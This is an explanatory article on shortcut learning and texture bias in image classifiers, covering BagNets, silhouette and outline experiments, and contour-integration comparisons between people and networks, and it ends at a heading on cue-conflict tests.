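# Shortcut learning and texture bias in image classifiers, and the attempts to make them use shape

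## How an image classifier learns, and what shape, texture and shortcut mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of what is in it, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Since about 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that an automatic procedure tunes on a large set of labelled photographs. The labels give the right answer for each photograph but not which property of the image the answer should rest on, so a network can end up relying on a property that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-known suspected case is texture bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that standard classifiers go by surface pattern where people go by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues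 (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and find that the networks rely mostly on the shape of small pieces of an object. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what "shape" and "texture" mean.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional network (CNN) processes the grid with small filters, each made up of, for example, 3 by 3 weights. It places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products, then slides the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the image. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives high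 values at vertical edges where the left side is bright and the right side is dark. Each layer applies many filters and sets negative sums to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps.

The receptive field of a unit in the network is the patch of the original image that can influence it. In this example, it is 3 pixels wide in the first layer. Each second-layer unit combines a 3 by 3 block of first-layer units, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide, and in the third layer it is 7. Real networks also merge neighbouring values or skip positions between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. By the last layers of a deep network, it usually covers the whole image, so the network can relate an ear in one corner to a tail in the other, although training may not lead it to do so.

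After the last filters, a typical modern CNN averages each feature map over all positions and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those averages. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, a unit that responds to fur adds to the "cat" score roughly in proportion to how much fur there is, wherever it is in the image.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by a method called stochastic gradient descent. The method measures the loss on a small batch of photographs. The loss is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The method then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

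Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of roughly 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes with another 50,000 for validation, and ResNet-50, a fifty-layer CNN from 2015. Geirhos and colleagues measured that ResNet-50 ranked the right class first for 76.1% of the validation photographs (top-1 accuracy) and among its top five for 92.9% (top-5 accuracy). A newer design, the vision transformer, does most of its work without sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches and passes them through layers of attention, an operation that can combine information from any of the patches. It can therefore relate distant parts of the image from its first layer on, while a CNN can do so only in later layers, where its receptive fields are large enough.

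### Edges, parts, objects

The growing receptive field suggests an explanation of how CNNs recognise objects, which most researchers accepted for years. Early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote two well-known 2015 reviews that describe it, one by Yann LeCun and co-authors and the other by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. The hypothesis was supported by images of what activates units in the upper layers, which often showed object parts. One group of psychologists also concluded that CNNs acquire shape representations like those of people, and CNNs were the best available predictors of activity in the brain areas that handle object recognition. People rely on shape more than on any other cue, which would explain why they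 can recognise objects in line drawings and cave paintings.

But finding a unit that responds to wheels does not show whether the network checks that the wheels sit under the body of a car or only adds up wheel-like patches, regardless of their arrangement. To tell the two apart, experimenters had to define shape.

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. If you slide a small window over a patch of fur or brickwork, the average brightness, the contrast and the mix of line directions hardly change. By this definition, a picture packed with bottles is a texture, though a single bottle is not, and the 2018 experiments used such pictures as the "texture" of the class bottle. Object shape is the set of contours, including inner ones, that describe an object's three-dimensional form. A silhouette keeps only the outer outline, filled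 with one colour.

Burgert and colleagues distinguish global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts, from local shape, the form of a small piece such as an ear or a stretch of contour. To separate the two, they cut a 224-pixel image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, which destroys the global arrangement but leaves many parts whole. A 6 by 6 grid shrinks the tiles to about 37 pixels and destroys much of the local shape too. The border between global and local therefore depends on the chosen tile size. They define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. The choice of definition matters for the picture packed with bottles, which counts as texture on the 2018 definition because its statistics are uniform, even though every bottle in it has a clear local shape.

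### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They distinguish this from overfitting, in which a network has only memorised its training images and fails on new ones drawn from the same source in the same way. A shortcut works on those new images but fails when the images change systematically, for example when the objects appear in new places or sizes. Classifiers are ordinarily tested on images held out at random from the same collection as the training images. Such a test cannot expose a shortcut, because whatever made it work in training is also present in the test images.

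A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates this with images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fit the data perfectly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small network without sliding filters learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on test images where position no longer predicted class. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the rule people intended. According to the paper, a CNN could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters treat all positions alike. The design of a network therefore also affects which shortcuts it can learn.

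The change of position is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. Such shifts can also seriously harm performance outside toy examples. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The rate was 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital system, without using the X-rays, would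 have scored 0.861 on the first test.

The images contained enough information for the network to use that rule. A second CNN, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, though most regions of the image were enough by themselves. The best evidence that the pneumonia networks did use the hospital comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only its split between the two sources. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but it is hard to explain why the AUC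 rose in one place and fell in the other unless the networks were using the hospital.

The other standard example concerns animals and their surroundings. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial image tagger that labelled a cow correctly on an alpine pasture but, for a cow on a beach, returned "water" and "beach" and no cow. They then measured the effect of a change of location by training a CNN on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that an animal's heat or movement sets off, at ten locations in the American Southwest. The network misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those locations on other days, and 41.04% of images from nine new locations with the same kinds of animals. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. The gap is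 usually attributed to backgrounds, but the lighting, the camera and its angle also change from place to place and probably account for some of it. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognising wildlife across regions, still tests on these pictures, together with others from the Serengeti.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Gradient descent doesn't make a network use two cues equally just because they are equally reliable. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show why.

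Let one input be a texture reading and the other a shape reading. For a cat they are 3 and 1, for an elephant −3 and −1, so both cues are always right and texture is three times as strong. The classifier multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Both weights start at zero. With y = +1 for cats and −1 for elephants, and the usual logistic loss, each training example changes the weights by

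$$\Delta(w_{\text{texture}},\, w_{\text{shape}}) \;=\; \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\cdot\text{score}}} \cdot (3,\,1)$$

where η is a small step size. The direction is the same for both animals, because multiplying the elephant's readings by its label of −1 gives (3, 1) again. So the weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1, and after any amount of training they equal some positive number *a* times (3, 1). An ordinary cat gets a score of *a*(9 + 1). A cat-shaped image with elephant skin has the readings −3 and 1, so its score is *a*(−9 + 1) = −8*a*, and the classifier answers "elephant". Shape was right every single time in training. It loses because its reading is smaller, and it pays for this twice, once when the weights grow and once when the score adds up, which is how a threefold difference in strength becomes a ninefold difference in influence.

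If the texture reading is zero instead, the score is *a*, which is still positive, so the answer is still "cat". The same classifier follows texture whenever the cues disagree but makes no errors when texture is removed. Which cue a classifier follows in a conflict is therefore a separate question from how much it depends on each cue, and Burgert and colleagues base much of their argument on this distinction.

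As the scores of the training images grow, the fraction in the formula shrinks towards zero, and the weights almost stop changing. A cue that has little weight by then will gain little more. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe in the 2020 paper that the standard loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

In a real network nobody sets the strengths by hand, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a way to estimate them before training. They took untrained, randomly initialised networks and tested how well a linear readout of the upper layers could identify the colour, shape or texture of an object in a synthetic image. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always agreed, so either was enough to classify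 the image. Each time, the networks relied more on the feature that had been easier to read out before training, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. When colour was available, shape even became harder to read out from some layers of one network than it had been before training.

This order puts shape ahead of texture, which makes it hard to use the result to explain texture bias. The images were plain geometric shapes filled with artificial patterns, very different from photographs of animals. The general rule that a classifier relies on the more accessible cue may be all that carries over, and which cue is more accessible has to be tested for each kind of image. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds to the list of influences, as its title indicates.

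A network can even prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string contained a feature that a single layer can extract. The second half contained a harder one that depends on whether bits differ from each other, so no single bit helps predict the label. The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but the network still preferred the easy feature when that one was correct only 80% of the time.

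Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works well except on polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. The simplest features need one piece. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate in bands along a line, so a five-band slab needs four. They trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 five-band slabs, each of which could give perfect accuracy alone. Then they shuffled features among the test examples, which breaks the link between a feature and the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 slabs made no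 difference.

They got the same result with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard CNNs, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their outputs. Yet one of the CNNs could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs to use.

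Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band slab and many columns of noise. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The two-cue calculation suggests a reason. In a three-band slab, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so if the two sides are equally common, the feature has no overall correlation with the label and its initial strength, the counterpart of shape's 1, is zero. The same is true of the hard half of Hermann and Lampinen's strings.

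The preference can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the slabs still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used only the noisy feature and stayed at about 95%. Neither averaging several networks nor training on crafted noise (small changes to an image computed to cause errors) fixed this.

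It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs. The datasets keep the features in separate coordinates or separate halves of an image, whereas a cat's fur and outline occupy the same pixels. Neither is as hard for an untrained network to detect as a slab. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous one, though only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group of images is more complex for the model than another. The extreme form of the bias, in which a network ignores every cue but one, is probably a limiting case. The graded form in the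 two-cue calculation needs much weaker assumptions.

### Changing the training images, and measuring the result

If the strength of a cue in the training data decides its weight, one remedy is to change the data. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, most commonly random crops and mirror images. In the two-cue example, suppose we repaint the training images so that the texture reading is 3 or −3 at random, whatever the animal. The updates to the texture weight now cancel on average, and only the shape weight grows. Most attempts to make networks use shape rely on this idea. But repainting or blurring real photographs changes much besides texture, so an improvement after augmentation does not prove that the network has switched to shape.

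To see whether such training helps under distribution shift, researchers test networks on images unlike ImageNet's, and five collections recur.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had told their annotators to leave out such renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the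 ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that several strong classifiers consistently got wrong, so low scores on it are partly a result of how the images were selected.

ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 50,000 photographs that people were paid to take in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. It covers 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It was meant to remove the biases that come from photographers' usual habits, but it has others. According to *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020), it is limited to common indoor objects that people can move and that are neither very large nor very small.

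Results on the last four are plain accuracies or error rates. For ImageNet-C the usual figure is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, before they average:

$$\text{mCE} \;=\; 100 \times \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

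Here E is the share of images the network gets wrong for corruption *c* at severity *s*. Lower mCE is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. ResNet-50 scores lower partly because it is more accurate in general, with an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first, and by that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Small differences between papers deserve some caution because, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions, research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

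## Recognition from small patches alone, and from silhouettes and outlines alone

If a CNN recognises a car by the arrangement of its parts, such as wheels under the body, it should fail when those parts are jumbled and succeed, as people do, when shown little more than an outline. In tests, networks trained on ordinary photographs often recognised objects whose parts were jumbled and mostly failed on outlines. The failures on outlines are harder to interpret, because a thin black outline on a white page is also unlike nearly everything in ImageNet.

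### A summary of texture that is almost enough

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture from one example. For that they needed a description that leaves out positions, since a texture's statistics are the same everywhere. They ran the example through VGG-19, a nineteen-layer CNN trained on ImageNet. For every pair of feature maps in a layer, they multiplied the two values at each position and added up the products:

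$$G_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k F_{ik}\,F_{jk}$$

Here F with the subscripts *i* and *k* is the value of map *i* at position *k*, and the table of all these sums is the layer's Gram matrix. An entry is high when two features tend to occur in the same places. Suppose a map for stripes has the values 1, 0, 2 and 0 at four positions, and a map for orange has 1, 0, 2 and 3. Their entry is 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5. Shuffling the positions the same way in both maps leaves the entry at 5. The Gram matrix therefore records that stripes and orange occur together, but not where.

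Gatys and colleagues made each new sample by starting from random noise and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of the example. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When the example was an ordinary photograph, the results kept small pieces of it but not their arrangement. Including more layers preserved larger pieces.

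Gatys and colleagues also measured how much information about objects the Gram matrix retains. They computed it for every ImageNet training image and trained a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums, to name the object from it. The classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy with the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer (a layer that merges neighbouring values). The complete VGG-19 reached 88.6%, so discarding every position lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They explained that a CNN's filters respond in the same way wherever a feature is, and the label "cat" does not depend on where the cat sits, so a classifier can identify the object without the positions.

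The Gram matrix discards the positions of VGG-19's units but keeps what each unit responds to. By the last pooling layer, the receptive field is 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. A single unit there could in principle respond to the complete outline of a cat, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response. Classification from Gram matrices therefore does not show that VGG-19 needs only texture. Ruling out the use of whole outlines requires a network whose units never receive more than a small patch.

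### Patches that vote

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network and called it BagNet. The name comes from an older method of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Before deep learning, computer vision systems used the same idea with small image features in place of words, and the best of them reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

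A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 by 3 filters have become 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it does not widen the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge made three versions, whose top units receive patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network classifies an image as follows:

1. It computes 2,048 features for each patch, using only the pixels inside that patch.
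2. It turns these features into a score for each of the 1,000 classes by weighted sums. These are the patch's votes.
3. It averages the votes for each class over all patches and applies softmax.

The result of this procedure does not depend on where a patch is or what lies next to it. A picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of an actual bicycle, because the network does not require a frame or a saddle. An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions, but its units have large receptive fields, so they can respond to how parts are arranged before the averaging.

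BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues used the same networks in their 2018 paper on texture bias and report slightly lower figures of 80.3% and 86.4%. They also report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, each of which covers less than 0.2% of the image, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

So local information is enough to classify most ImageNet images, and a high score on ImageNet is no evidence that a network uses global shape. Still, Geirhos and colleagues report that the 33-pixel BagNet has nearly twice the top-5 error of ResNet-50, 13.6% against 7.1%. ResNet-50's advantage might come from global shape, but it could equally come from somewhat larger pieces, such as a whole head instead of an eye. Geirhos and colleagues also found that small patches are no longer enough once the photographs have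 been repainted in random styles.

The success of small patches doesn't show that texture is enough. Because a BagNet's final step is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could calculate exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer. Much of the evidence lay along the edges of objects and, for animals, on eyes and legs. The network identified flamingos by their beaks and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the most informative patches often showed fingers in front of something greenish, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. The network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the apple-like edges of some sliced cucumber. A 33-pixel patch can contain texture, such as the guacamole-like surface of a green blanket, or a local shape, such as a beak, so BagNets can't settle which matters more.

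### How far ordinary networks resemble BagNets

A network can classify images without using the arrangement of their parts, but this does not prove that ordinary networks ignore it. Brendel and Bethge compared ordinary networks with BagNets in several ways and found that VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, was the most similar.

One experiment scrambled photographs with the texture algorithm of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local pieces but loses their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the algorithm builds an image to reproduce statistics from inside a CNN of the VGG family, so it is not so surprising that VGG-16 gives similar answers. The algorithm is also known not to work with ResNets and DenseNets, two newer families of deep CNNs,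 so this test covers only the older VGG design.

A BagNet adds up the evidence from separate patches, so blanking out several well-separated patches changes a class score by exactly the sum of the changes from blanking each one alone. This need not hold for a network that relates a wheel to a saddle, because the effect of the wheel on the score may depend on whether the saddle is there. Brendel and Bethge also tested whether other networks add up evidence in this way. They divided images into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one patch at a time and then all together, which blanked about a quarter of the image. They found few interactions in VGG-16 between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and stronger interactions in deeper and more accurate networks.

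Finally, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's votes to choose the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of an image, and masked them. Masking the squares chosen with the 17-pixel BagNet cut the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. The best of four standard methods for locating important pixels, all of which had access to the tested network's internals, cut it only to 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48. The ordinary networks therefore depend on much the same small regions as BagNets. This is limited evidence that they classify images the way BagNets do, because a network that assembled parts into wholes would also do worse without a bird's eyes and beak. I would not go beyond Brendel and Bethge's own conclusion that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", and that deeper ones take larger spatial relationships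 into account.

### Figurines, outlines and silhouettes

The opposite approach is to remove nearly everything except shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues did this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), which reports five experiments, all using VGG-19 and three also using AlexNet. They did not retrain the networks. Every object belonged to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers usually counted a network as right if the correct class was among its top five.

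| Images | VGG-19 right | AlexNet right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes filled with another object's surface | 8 by shape, 7 by texture | not tested | all, by shape |
| 20 glass figurines | 2 | 0 | all |
| 40 outlines | 2 | 1 | all |
| 40 black silhouettes | 20 | 15 | nearly all |
| 6 silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 5 | not tested | 28% |
| 6 silhouettes with serrated edges | 0 | not tested | 92% |

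People had to name the object themselves, and the last two percentages are for images shown for one second. Baker and colleagues checked only informally that people could name the filled silhouettes, figurines and outlines.

The filled silhouettes in the first experiment included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 images and a lower one for 17. Manufactured objects and animals differed much more: the shape's class was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons: sofas come in any pattern while leopards do not, animals change their outline with every pose, and tools have distinctive local pieces, such as the claw of a hammer. But most of the network's answers matched neither shape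 nor texture; for example, it classified an aeroplane with otter fur as "hatchet", "nail" or "hook".

More recent networks do better on such images, though still much worse than people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) combined computer models of objects with mismatched textures. When only the outer contour was visible, the answers of five top-performing networks matched the object's shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture.

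In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues used photographs of glass figurines, which keep an object's three-dimensional form but have the wrong material. Neither network ranked the right class first for any of them. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site", an otter "oxygen mask" and a polar bear "can opener". Its two successes were a shark and a grand piano, and it then failed on five more glass pianos. Many of the wrong answers were kitchen objects made of glass or metal, which suggests that the material biased the networks towards those classes.

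The outlines in the third experiment had no such competing surface, but they were no easier for VGG-19, so surfaces were not the only problem. On average, the network ranked the correct class 328th out of 1,000. "Envelope" ranked first or second for 14 of the 40 drawings, probably because a photograph of an envelope is also mostly white with a few thin dark lines.

VGG-19 did much better on black silhouettes, in the fourth experiment. It ranked the right class first for 12 of the 40 and in the top five for another 8. This roughly agrees with earlier work by Jonas Kubilius and co-authors, who had found about 40% accuracy on silhouettes and taken it as a sign that networks represent shape. Since all the silhouettes were the same flat black, they differed only in their contours, and a network with no information about shape could not have placed the right class in its top five for half of them.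 The errors suggest that VGG-19 was using local features of the contour rather than the overall form. One silhouette showed a bear whose contour had been simplified into mostly straight lines. People still recognised a bear, but VGG-19 answered "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear in overall form.

### Rearranging the parts

Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks used pieces of contour without regard to how they fit together, and tested this in their fifth experiment. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and made two versions of each. In one, they cut up the object and rearranged its parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the global shape but gave the contour a sawtooth edge.

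VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six rearranged objects, and it labeled the shirt "sweatshirt". The average probability of the right class fell by a factor of 2.26 after the rearrangement. Ten students who viewed the same images for one second named 28% of them, and unlimited time raised this only to 37%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 23% in one place, but the scores for the individual objects average 28%.) The network classified none of the serrated versions correctly, while ten other students named 92% of them.

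The test used only six objects, all chosen because the network already recognised them. The scoring also favoured the network, which had five guesses while the students had one. Several students did recognise pieces, such as "a broken guitar" for the violin, but would not have called the result a violin. The network often labelled the serrated images as poodles and other curly-haired dogs, so the sawtooth had removed the old local shape and added a new one that pointed to the wrong class. This may partly explain why the network failed on those images.

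The rearrangement result has held up despite its small sample. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, repeated the test with animal silhouettes, changing their configuration but keeping their local features. This made people less accurate, but not the networks. Changes to the networks' design and training meant to make them more like the brain did not give them the human sensitivity to configuration.

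*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives 86 models a stricter test, using pairs of images that arrange the same pieces into objects of different categories. The two images share their local texture, and a model gets credit only for recognising both. A pure bag-of-patches model cannot pass, because it must give both images the same answer. A model that uses both shape and texture can still score well, because the test does not set one against the other. As the title indicates, the models differ in this ability, so a result for VGG-19 should not be taken to represent all networks.

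### Hundreds of networks

VGG-19 and AlexNet were already old in 2018. A more recent study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, as Südostschweiz reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some images were plain black silhouettes, and some showed only a surface, such as fur, with no contour. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline, much like the picture full of bottles that Geirhos and colleagues counted as a texture.

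None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the networks labelled cats "crossword puzzle". The press coverage attributes the weakness to a reliance on local details, surface patterns and textures, but the gap on silhouettes isn't enough to establish that. Labelling a cat "crossword puzzle" may be the same sort of error as labelling a line drawing "envelope", with the network responding to flat black and white.

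*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) made an even larger comparison, testing 50 people and 1,038 networks on object contours with gaps. The objects came from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The researchers reduced each photograph to its contours, then broke these into fragments at nine levels of density. The fragments were either short lines that followed the contour or dots, which have no direction. Joining such fragments into one continuous form, called contour integration, requires relating pieces that do not touch. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose a category.

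People and most of the networks made almost no errors on the intact contours. In the 2018 outline experiment, by contrast, VGG-19 never ranked the correct class first. Choosing among 12 categories is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and many of the networks are newer, but the result still shows that networks can recognise line drawings in at least some settings.

On fragmented pictures, however, people still reached 50% accuracy with only 35% of the fragments in place, while most networks that had to answer with their ordinary ImageNet classes stayed close to guessing. Lonnqvist and colleagues then trained a new linear readout for the networks on 120 fragmented pictures at each level. With this readout, the networks roughly equalled people on the sparsest pictures, but the same proportional increase in fragments raised human accuracy about three times as much as it raised the networks'.

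The number of training images best predicted a network's score, with a correlation of 0.81, and the network's design mattered little. Networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human scores, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text, came close to human scores without the extra readout. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary by the same group, states that all the networks scored far below people on fragments. That is true of most of the 1,038 networks but not of GPT-4o, which was not one of them.

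The two accounts also differ on what contour integration is good for. Both people and networks did better with lines than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the size of this advantage the integration bias, and report that networks with a larger bias were also more accurate on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C (a correlation of 0.67 across 50 networks). The 2026 summary stresses that networks can recognise full-colour photographs perfectly without integrating contours, and calls the two abilities seemingly independent. I think the summary's reading is safer, because networks trained on more images tend to have a larger integration bias, and the extra training could easily improve accuracy on corrupted images in some other way.

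### Are silhouettes simply unfamiliar?

A network that fails on silhouettes may be relying on texture, or it may fail because it was not trained on such images. ImageNet leaves out drawings, whereas people grow up with picture books and road signs. A network might use shape well in photographs and still fail on a drawing because its early filters were not trained on large empty areas and thin black lines. That failure would be due to distribution shift and would reveal little about which cue the network normally uses.

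Baker and colleagues' own results give this objection some force. When they changed the colour of the 40 black silhouettes, VGG-19's score fell from 20 to 7 for white shapes on black and to 9 for red shapes on white. A cannon it had recognised in black became a "fire engine" in red. When they reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, it recognised only 3. All these versions kept the same contours, so if the network could extract enough shape from the black silhouettes to name the objects, something else about the images prevented it from doing so in the other versions. They concede that outlines are odd things to meet in nature, and that failing on them does not rule out the use of shape in ordinary photographs. They also suggest that a CNN may treat the line itself as the object, which would explain answers such as "hook" and "safety pin".

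When a classifier fails to recognise a silhouette because something is missing, the missing texture is only one possible cause. A silhouette of an animal also lacks colour, shading, eyes and all the contours inside the outline, and usually the background.

The objection that the images are unfamiliar applies much less to the rearranged silhouettes. A camel silhouette in pieces is at least as unfamiliar as a whole silhouette, so if unfamiliarity were the main problem, VGG-19 should have done far worse on the pieces. It did only slightly worse, while people could hardly name them. The network must have used the contour, since a black silhouette has no surface pattern inside it. The best evidence in the 2018 paper therefore supports local shape rather than texture, as Baker and colleagues also concluded. Burgert and colleagues proposed something close to this seven years later.

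Further training can help show whether a network fails on a new kind of picture because it is unfamiliar or because the network lacks an ability. If the pictures are merely unfamiliar, a little training on them should be enough. For contour fragments, training a new readout on top of an unchanged network helped but left most of the gap, so unfamiliar answers and formats are not the whole explanation. Changing the network itself helps more. Doshi (2025) found that CNNs trained for ordinary object recognition do not integrate contours as people do, but that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can teach them to. Networks retrained on silhouettes likewise learn to recognise them. Lonnqvist and colleagues added fragmented pictures to the training of a small ResNet, which improved its score on fragments but slightly lowered its score on colour photographs. CNNs can therefore learn to use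 contours much more than they do when trained on photographs alone.

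## Images whose shape and texture disagree: the cue-conflict test

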